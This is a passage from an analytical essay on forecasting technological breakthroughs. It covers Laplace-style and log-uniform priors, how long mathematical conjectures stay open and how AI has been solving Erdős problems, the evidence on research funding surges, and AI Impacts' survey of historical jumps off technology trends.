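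Another objection is that research has no natural unit for a trial. Davidson's answer, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) repeats, is to choose the first-trial probability to match a judgment about a longer period, such as a 10% chance of success in the first twenty years. Counting trials in months or years then gives almost the same forecast. But this doesn't settle whether to count time rather than researchers or computation.

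### Counting effort instead of years

In a second version, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. A field with 1,000 researcher-years behind it completes a trial after ten more, while one with 100,000 needs another 1,000.

Davidson had two reasons for measuring research effort in percentage increases. He didn't know even roughly how much effort AGI would take, so he thought going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 was about as likely to succeed as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He also relied on an economic model of research in which steady technological progress requires ever more researchers. In that model, each 1% increase in cumulative research improves the technology by a fixed percentage, and he assumed that each such improvement was equally likely to produce AGI.

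A field that grows at a steady percentage completes the same number of these trials every year, and a faster-growing field completes more. Davidson defined normal growth as 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimated from counts of papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. Each year of AI research therefore counted as roughly two and a half normal years, so the 64 failed years became 160 and the 16 remaining years became 40. With the first-trial probability still at 1/300, the forecast is 40 ÷ 499, or 8%.

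Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances. Here it raised the forecast, because the first-trial probability was so low that the extra failures reduced the forecast only slightly. A third version, which counted the computation used to build the largest AI system, gave about 15%. Davidson's overall estimate, which combined all three versions and left some probability that AGI is impossible, was also about 8%. Other plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. These figures show what someone could reasonably have believed at the start of 2021 from the inputs alone, and they are not forecasts for today.

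The choice of starting assumption matters even more when one applies the simpler rules to effort. If effort in a forty-year-old field has always grown by 11% a year and continues to do so, the next ten years will add 1.84 times the effort so far. With effort in place of time, the t ÷ (T + t) rule then gives a chance of a breakthrough in those ten years of 1.84 ÷ (1 + 1.84), or 65%. With calendar years, the same rule gives 10 ÷ (40 + 10), or 20%.

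Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a different assumption for problems such as fusion power, whose difficulty we may not know even to the nearest factor of ten. In his model, a problem has some fixed difficulty and yields once total effort reaches it. The forecaster treats every doubling of effort as equally likely to be the one that succeeds, up to some largest plausible amount. Statisticians call this a *log-uniform* prior. Once a field has spent some effort without success, the forecaster rules out every difficulty up to that amount and spreads the probability over what remains. If the problem could still take up to K times the effort so far, then

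chance of success before cumulative effort grows k-fold = log k ÷ log K

For k = 2.84 and K = 1,000, this is 15%. Other limits give other answers:

| Assumption about difficulty | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| t ÷ (T + t) rule, applied to effort | 65% |
| Log-uniform, up to 10 times the effort so far | 45% |
| Log-uniform, up to 100 times | 23% |
| Log-uniform, up to 1,000 times | 15% |
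| Log-uniform, up to 1,000,000 times | 8% |
| Davidson's researcher-year method, 1/300 | 6% |

Every row describes the same field, with the same forty years of failure and the same growth. The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest only because the forecasters held different beliefs about how hard the problem is. Under the t ÷ (T + t) rule, the next 1% of effort has about a 1% chance of success. Under the log-uniform prior that allows the total effort needed to be up to a thousand times the effort so far, it has about a 0.14% chance.

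Two people who disagree about such a field will therefore learn little by arguing over its failures. They would do better to ask each other how much more effort the problem could plausibly take, and why. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can answer that question more sensibly than they can choose the abstract parameter that other formulas require. He treats the log-uniform prior as a rough approximation, and it can fail badly if, for example, people know a slow but certain way to solve the problem.

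### How long mathematical conjectures last

A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, asked whether any set of solved problems follows the kind of distribution such models assume. We can test this with mathematical conjectures, because we often know when each one was proposed and when it was proved or disproved.

The test concerns the *hazard rate*, the chance that someone will solve an open problem in the next unit of time. Laplace's rule assumes that each problem has a constant but unknown hazard rate. In a large group of problems, the easy ones would then be solved first, and the group's hazard rate would fall as the remaining problems aged. If the group's rate stays constant instead, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as a new one.

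In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, Asya Bergal collected conjectures from Wikipedia and calculated what fraction were still open at each age. The calculation includes unsolved conjectures for as long as they have been open, so it isn't based only on successes. The data closely fitted a constant rate of solution with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has a 6% chance of being solved in the next ten years, whatever its age. The t ÷ (T + t) rule gives 50% for a ten-year-old conjecture and 17% for a fifty-year-old one, and its estimate doesn't fall to 6% until the conjecture is about 164 years old.

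This looks like strong evidence against the simple rules, but some of the gap may come from which conjectures people remember. A problem solved within a few years rarely becomes famous enough for a Wikipedia list, so the list probably makes young problems look harder than they are. Bergal also notes that people may forget old unsolved conjectures.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from the same source, 60 of them solved. They too found that a constant hazard rate fitted reasonably well, at 1% a year, or about 10% in ten years. But they could not rule out several other patterns, and they doubted that the data were enough to identify the true one. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population and presumably with the number of mathematicians. If each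 mathematician's chance of solving an old problem falls while the number of mathematicians rises, the two trends can cancel out and make the hazard rate look constant.

Hisano and Sornette still offered a forecast for one famous problem, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Two earlier writers had put the chance of a solution by 2024 at about 50%, using only 18 problems that mathematicians had already solved. Hisano and Sornette put it at 41%. A 1% chance of a solution each year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated, so their figure appears to include four decades in which they already knew nobody had solved it. At the same rate, the 12 years that remained give only 11%. Nobody solved it by 2024, which was the more likely outcome if the chance of a solution was 41% or 11%,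 and about as likely as not if it was 50%.

The conjectures are also relevant to another objection to Davidson's method, that it treats every trial as equally likely to succeed. One contributor to *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* pointed out that technology improves, so later attempts should have better chances. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. After a few decades, these models' forecasts were within a factor of two of those from his method, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that only one may be left. However, he tried only a few such models, and none covers a sudden change in researchers' tools.

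### AI and open mathematical problems

Mathematics had such a change in 2026. Much of the evidence concerns the more than a thousand problems that Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left scattered through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026.

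The list was shrinking quickly even before AI systems contributed much. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, when he had catalogued fewer than 1,000. That is nearly 7% of the list per year, compared with about 1% or less for the conjectures on Wikipedia. Some of these changes only recorded proofs that people had found years earlier, but the gap still suggests that a rate taken from famous conjectures is far too low for obscure ones. Many of the obscure ones may have received little work since Erdős posed them, and if hardly anyone has tried to solve a problem, its fifty years on a list are weak evidence that it is difficult.

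Some problems listed as open had already been solved, so their apparent decades of failure never happened. In December 2025 two young enthusiasts used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to solve Problem 333, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind described a search through 700 problems that the site labelled open, which dealt with 13 of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, and warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The old solutions tell us more about poor record-keeping than about AI.

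Later results were harder to dismiss. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation.

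Announcements like these can't be used to estimate a new base rate, because companies publicize successes and seldom list the problems their systems failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). They fixed a list of 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. Every proof had to be checkable by computer. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of the problems, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution. The other four solved none.

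The first run removes the problems that suit the model best, so a second run of the same model on the rest should do worse. That 3% is therefore not a hazard rate that implies steady progress from repeated runs. A new model can raise the rate for the whole list at once, as Astra did. The chance of a solution now depends heavily on which models exist and how much people spend on running them, and a yearly rate averaged over the past 150 years includes neither.

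New datasets may exaggerate how much AI has sped up the solving of open problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of the 329 with a known date, 36 were posed in 2026. If people pose new problems and solve them with AI within months, the average time to a solution will fall even if older problems are no closer to being solved. What counts as a solution also varies. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, applies only when an outside force acts on the fluid.

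Solutions to a few very famous problems would be better evidence about the old base rate than solutions to dozens of obscure ones, because the Wikipedia lists consist of famous problems. In early December 2026 a news aggregator, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page, carried reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model had posted a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet decided what to do about the prize. If the proof is correct, it will be hard to keep using 1% a year for famous conjectures. The lesson would not apply directly to fields such as fusion, where nobody can make thousands of cheap attempts and have a computer check each one.

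### What these formulas leave out

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they take into account that a field has not yet succeeded, but not any measure of how close it has come. Davidson accepts this, and says his forecasts for the next few years were too high because the AI systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. He meant his result as a starting point, to be adjusted with other evidence. Epoch AI adds that the method is unsuitable when people know what fraction of the progress needed has been made, though this is hard to measure for AGI.

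In laser fusion, researchers could measure how close they were to ignition. By August 2021 they had been trying for about sixty years, and the t ÷ (T + t) rule would have put the chance of ignition in the next five years at about 8%. But that month, a record shot at the National Ignition Facility yielded about two-thirds as much energy as the laser delivered. Anyone who knew that had good reason to put the chance far above 8%, and ignition came sixteen months later.

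## Do more money and more researchers bring a breakthrough closer?

If success depends on effort rather than time, a field can reach a breakthrough sooner by increasing its effort. How much sooner depends on its *research productivity*, which is the rate of progress divided by the effort behind it. For example, if two fields both improve their best systems by 10% a year, but one has 1,000 researchers and the other has 2,000, the smaller field is twice as productive.

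### The cost of keeping a trend going

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms, and found that effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply in all of them. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but each came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A workforce of the early 1970s size would by then have needed about 36 years for each doubling.

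If the eighteenfold increase took about 45 years, the number of researchers grew by 6.6% a year. Chips kept improving at the same rate throughout, because the extra people only made up for the falling productivity of each one. Rising investment is therefore weak evidence that a breakthrough is near, since a field may need it just to stay on its old trend.

Extra effort still helps, and a simple model shows roughly how much. Suppose a technology's performance depends only on cumulative effort, as in the economic model Davidson used, and that yearly effort has long grown by 6.6%. If a funder doubles yearly effort and growth continues at the old rate from the higher level, a breakthrough that was five years away arrives in 2.7 years, one 16 years away in ten, and one 40 years away in about 30. The doubling can never bring a breakthrough forward by more than 11 years, because yearly effort would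 have doubled in that time anyway. In a field where effort already triples every year, it brings a breakthrough forward by less than eight months.

Part of the fall in productivity comes from measuring progress in percentages. An essay from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives the example of crop yields. If a yield of 100 units rises by 1.5 a year, it grows by 1.5%, but once it reaches 150, the same gain is only 1%. If research effort stayed constant, Bloom and colleagues would count this as a decline in productivity, while others would say the researchers are achieving as much as ever. A forecaster should use the units in which the threshold is stated. If farmers need a yield of 180, steady gains of 1.5 units a year will get there from 150 in twenty years without any extra researchers.

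Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes Bloom and colleagues' explanation that ideas have become harder to find. The productivity figures alone can't show which view is right, because badly organized research would lower them too. The cause matters to a funder, who may be able to fix bad organization but can't make the same discoveries available again.

### What happens when funding surges

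These calculations assume that twice the money buys twice the effort. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that it buys less. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay only slightly increases the number of scientists, so when the US government spent more, much of the money went on raises for existing researchers. Pay rose most for those in defence-related work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rises.

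Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. At the upper end, a programme credited with 150 units of extra research would have produced only 100. Higher pay for researchers also makes research more expensive for companies that receive no government money, so some of the public effort replaces private effort.

The most closely studied surge in effort is the doubling of the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found no clear evidence of a matching rise in scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of American papers, although their share of the country's basic research budget had grown. The paper also cites a study of scientists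 who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant, which found that a grant had a small effect on how much its winner published.

McNally (2012), in *2012 American Society for Clinical Investigation Presidential Address*, took the opposite view, that the larger budget effectively doubled scientific output. Her evidence is a chart of the number of papers each year that match the words "cancer" and "cardiovascular" in PubMed. But PubMed includes papers from all over the world, and The Scientist's *Is the NIH budget saturated?* points out that papers from outside the United States rose over the same years. Without comparing American papers with those from elsewhere, one cannot tell how much of the growth came from the money. Freeman and Van Reenen, who hold the other view, acknowledge that counting papers cannot rule out that doubling the budget produced better ones.

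The effect on researchers is clearer. After 2003 the NIH's budget stopped keeping up with inflation, and by 2007 it was worth 6.6% less than in 2004. Meanwhile, universities had expanded, and in 2006 the NIH received 43% more applications for its main type of research grant than in 1998. It made 6,061 awards, slightly fewer than the 6,266 it had made before the doubling. According to *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012), a typical grant also rose from $247,000 a year in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009. Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*, found that researchers spent significantly more time writing proposals than before the doubling, which left less time for research.

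Freeman and Van Reenen blame much of this on speed. They assume that setting up five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of laboratories opened at once, opening one a year for five years causes 5 units of disruption in total, while opening all five together causes 25.

Hiring has a similar problem even if nobody cuts the budget. A field of 100 scientists that loses 5% of them each year must hire five a year to stay the same size. To grow to 150 in five years, it must hire 15 to 17 a year. After that it needs only seven or eight a year, so the young people who trained during the surge compete for about half as many openings. While the NIH budget was doubling, the number of postdoctoral researchers grew rapidly, but the number of scientists running their own laboratories hardly changed.

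Researchers in a very large field may also find it harder to recognize new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field grows, its list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year. The correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next year's rises from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. They suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to famous papers, and that when many new ideas arrive together, they prevent one another from spreading.

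They also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it built on. The last column below shows their estimated shares multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers per year in the field | Share with more disruption than consolidation | Share in the most disruptive 5% of papers | Number of papers in that 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
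| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers as another produces only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which again suggests diminishing returns. Field size may not be the only cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that researchers in a young field explore widely, and that the field grows only after they have settled on a productive set of ideas. They find that size has an effect beyond that of time, but their data can't rule out other explanations.

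A blog commentary on *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning (AI based on many-layered neural networks). If someone can download a method and see within a day that it works better, it doesn't need to resemble a famous paper. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) connects deep learning's rapid progress to benchmarks, the shared tests on which AI researchers compare their systems. A surge of money and researchers is therefore more likely to bring a breakthrough closer in a field where people can check results easily.

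### When a surge finds cheap gains

All this evidence comes from fields that were already large. The same money achieves much more in a neglected field. A hundred researcher-years triple the cumulative effort in a field that has had 50, but add only 2% in a field that has had 5,000. If every doubling of cumulative effort is equally likely to succeed, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, those researcher-years are about 55 times as likely to bring success in the neglected field. This assumes that solving either problem could take the same multiple of the effort already spent. With a surge of effort, a neglected field can produce in months results that nobody had looked for in decades. AI laboratories' work on competition mathematics may be an example.

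A neglected problem is hard to tell from a hopeless one, since both have few researchers and flat performance. The reason so few people work on the problem can help distinguish them. If nobody had the money or the instruments, or other problems offered better rewards, the lack of progress is weak evidence that the problem is hard. If able groups tried and left, a forecaster should find out what stopped them and whether that has changed.

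The first newcomers provide the best evidence of whether a field has easy gains. If it does, small teams should improve on the field's best results soon after they arrive, often with methods already routine elsewhere. If effort rises tenfold but progress continues at the old rate, the easy gains probably never existed. If progress is fast at first and then slows while effort keeps rising, the newcomers have probably used up the easy gains, and a forecaster who extends the early trend will be too optimistic.

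It is also hard to know whether money caused a field's progress, because funders prefer fields that already look promising. *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes how the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens handled a related problem in studying the effect of research spending on the wider economy. They looked for spending changes whose causes were unrelated to economic conditions, such as the expansion of space research during the US-Soviet rivalry. To measure what money does for a single field, one would similarly look for surges in funding that began for reasons unrelated to the field's recent progress.

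### The wait between research and results

Many studies of funding surges end before the most important results could have appeared. The US National Academies have published several versions of a "tire tracks" chart, which links computing research at universities and companies to the industries that grew out of it. Their report *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* includes industries with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and describes incubation periods of "years and even decades". Personal computers passed $1 billion in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s, according to Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Software that focuses a camera by recognizing faces grew out of earlier government-funded work on how computers represent images and detect motion, according to the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020).

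If results take 15 years and effort grows by 11% a year, today's results come from work done when the field was about a fifth of its present size. Dividing today's progress by today's effort therefore makes research look nearly five times less productive than it was. A surge that began two years ago may have had no effect on the products now on sale.

However, we can't use the charts to estimate the chance that research will lead to an industry. They were made by tracing large industries back to the research behind them, so they leave out projects that led nowhere. A technical breakthrough also comes well before a billion dollars of revenue, so the wait for it is shorter.

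### Ideas and computation in AI

AI research seems to have had diminishing returns too. Besiroglu (2020) measured effort in areas of machine learning by the number of different authors who published on them, and progress by benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. *What's New Under the Sun* reports that the added effort did not visibly speed up progress, so progress per author fell. One possible reason is that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports some evidence of this, but adds that a large enough rise in resources could make up for it.

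Counting authors leaves out the computation they use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. It describes progress from better methods as *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same ability. According to the paper, better algorithms cut the training time for a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

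Researchers disagree about whether the ideas behind such gains would work on any computer or only alongside ever more computation. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They found that new methods had a negligible effect on how quickly models improve with size and data. Their main analysis therefore assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation for small and large models.

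Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that the savings in computation from better algorithms depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues report the paper's estimates as 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If most gains need growing computation, a shortage of chips or electricity would also slow the progress that people credit to ideas.

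Suppose algorithms improve tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 on some scale, while computation stays at 100. At one extreme, capability is algorithms times computation, so it rises from 10,000 to 100,000. At the other, an algorithm is useful only up to the level of computation available, so capability stays at 10,000 until developers buy more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the gains have mostly favoured large models but offer another reason. Developers expected more computation every year, so they looked for methods that would suit it. If computation had stopped growing, they might have looked for other methods and found them. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, because algorithms and computation improved together throughout.

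The dispute also affects who can see a breakthrough coming. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefit depends on scale may look modest in a small test. A university group could then abandon an important idea after measuring a slight improvement, while a company with a hundred times the computation would see a large one.

### AI systems as researchers

AI companies now use their own models to help improve the next ones. Better algorithms make more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. In their model, that happens if

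return to research × effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both growth rates at threefold a year, so the return is 1. They estimate from past models that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. Each point must therefore add at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

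The best available evidence suggests that each point raises productivity by less than the 15% threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

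Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But the threshold could be lower than 15%. Another estimate in the paper puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% from the engineers' estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

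Even a loop below the threshold adds to progress. At 9% per point, each gain in efficiency eventually leads to another a little over half as large, so the original gain and those that follow add up to more than twice the original.

The loop could also weaken if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 units of work, and AI cuts one of them to 5. The total falls from 100 to 55, but further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 50. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow until AI could improve the other process. AI researchers may also have to wait for experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024.

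Whether or not the loop becomes self-sustaining, AI labour makes the number of researchers a worse measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends 40% of its research budget on people, 50% on experiments and 10% on AI labour. In one year it increases its staff by 10%, triples its experiments and uses ten times as much AI labour. Its effort grows by a factor of

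1.1^0.4 × 3^0.5 × 10^0.1 ≈ 2.3

An observer who counted only people would report 10% growth when effort had more than doubled. If progress then sped up, the observer might attribute it to more productive research rather than to the laboratory's extra effort. AIs that do research also improve with each new model. Rough estimates in the paper imply that a one-point gain on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more of them.

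OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting share may have been very small, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what any laboratory spends on AI labour. Outsiders therefore know that headcounts understate effort at the leading AI companies but can't yet tell by how much.

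## How often does progress jump off its trend?

A forecaster who extends a field's trend needs to know how often progress jumps off it. AI Impacts spent several years looking for such jumps in the history of technology. In the trends it studied, it found about one large, clear jump per hundred trends per decade. The rate for ordinary trends is probably lower, because the researchers sought out trends with jumps.

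### How the search worked

Researchers at AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped off its trend. They asked for ideas on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

Any technology has many possible metrics. A better cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, could raise the amount each worker cleans in a day, lower the cost or reduce injuries. The researchers chose metrics that people care about and that had usable data. They excluded contrived metrics, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and the first instance of something. When a new brand of scooter goes on sale, for example, the number of those scooters in the world rises from zero to one, which equals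 infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate of zero.

They then used the formula to calculate how large a jump each improvement was. In their example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The jump is (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5, or 95 years. In a field that had been gaining 10 units a year, the same machine would be a jump of only 15 years.

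Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke from an established trend or might be normal variation in an irregular one. The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| 10 years or more, and clear | 20 | 16 of 38 (42%) |
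| 100 years or more, and clear | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, or about 1% in a decade. This is the average of the trends' separate rates. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years gives only about 0.02% a year, because some trends cover thousands of years. For example, if one trend has a jump in 100 years and another has none in 4,900, their average rate is 0.5% a year, but together they had one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02% a year. The long trends have poor early data and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the higher figure is probably the better starting point for a modern field.

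### Why the count is probably too high

AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common large jumps are, because people remember trends with jumps more easily and so are more likely to suggest them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest 12 of those 50 but only 26 of the other 950. The sample of 38 then has jumps in 32% of its trends, more than six times the true share of 5%. The bound isn't strict, because AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

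Poor early data can also create jumps that never happened. When records are missing, past progress looks slower than it was, and dividing by too low a rate makes the next improvement look too big. If a metric gained 1 unit a year but the surviving records show only 0.05, a gain of 10 units over ten years looks like a jump of 190 years. Cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts thinks it may not know about earlier machines. Its figures for book production have only one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising.

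The number and size of the jumps also depend on the curve used for the expected trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of at least ten years if the trend is a straight line or steady percentage growth, but none if it is a curve that rises faster than either. Using the faster-rising curve also shrinks the jump made by the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

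### What came before the jumps

Nuclear weapons pass these checks. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and still more than 3,000 years if one fits a straight line to the earlier trend or leaves out gunpowder. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the huge gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions.

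A surge in effort did come before this jump. The United States spent more than $20 billion, in 2014 dollars, on the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. But that spending followed a scientific discovery. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists began to think such a bomb was plausible only in about 1939, and governments may have spent so much because scientists could already see the jump coming. The project was secret, but an outsider able to track spending on explosives would have had good reason to expect something.

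In superconductivity, the surprise came first. Researchers had been raising the record temperature since 1911, and theory seemed to set a limit of about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one did so at 93. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the second gain was worth

(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* calculates that the 1986 record was only 26 years ahead of the previous trend. But the record broke the supposed limit and pointed to a new class of materials, so it was a better warning of the 1987 jump than the temperature alone suggested. Researchers then quickly found a series of better ceramics. The discovery was not pure chance, since people had been looking for warmer superconductors for 75 years, but no sign of it was visible in a chart of earlier records.

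The largest departure from the trend in chess programs came in 2008 and equalled only four years of progress at the usual rate. Part of it came from a change in the test, because the Swedish association that rates the programs moved some of them to faster computers just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings also rose sharply on other lists that kept their old hardware, so some of the progress was real. The Swedish list rates programs on standard computers, so it could not have recorded a jump by a purpose-built machine such as Deep Blue.

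Ten events produced all the large, clear jumps in the investigation.

| Event | Metric | Jump in years | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Little is known |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Message speed | 2,085 | Telegraphs on land, failed attempts at sea |
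| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Message speed | 1,335 | Years of fundraising after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A wartime wish to shell Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Longer-range aircraft and a newspaper's prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
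| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | The discovery of fission, then a surge in effort |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Crossing speed of weapons | About 500 | Rockets that improved faster than aircraft |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Record temperature | 140 | A surprising material found in 1986 |

Only nuclear weapons and superconductors came soon after a surprise in basic science. In several other cases, somebody paid to push one feature to an extreme, and the result wasn't very useful. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

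The flight and the missile were easier to foresee. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But no flight could count as an Atlantic crossing until aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then they were around four times as fast as the ships. A chart of record Atlantic crossings would have shown nothing unusual before 1919, but a chart of the speed and range of aircraft would have shown the jump coming. Likewise, a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so had to be much faster than any aircraft.

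Jumps also tend to be followed by faster progress. In a quick check, the researchers found that 15 of the 38 trends had changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. They did not test the pattern formally. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a clear jump should be slower to assume that the old pace will return.

### A sample drawn without looking for jumps

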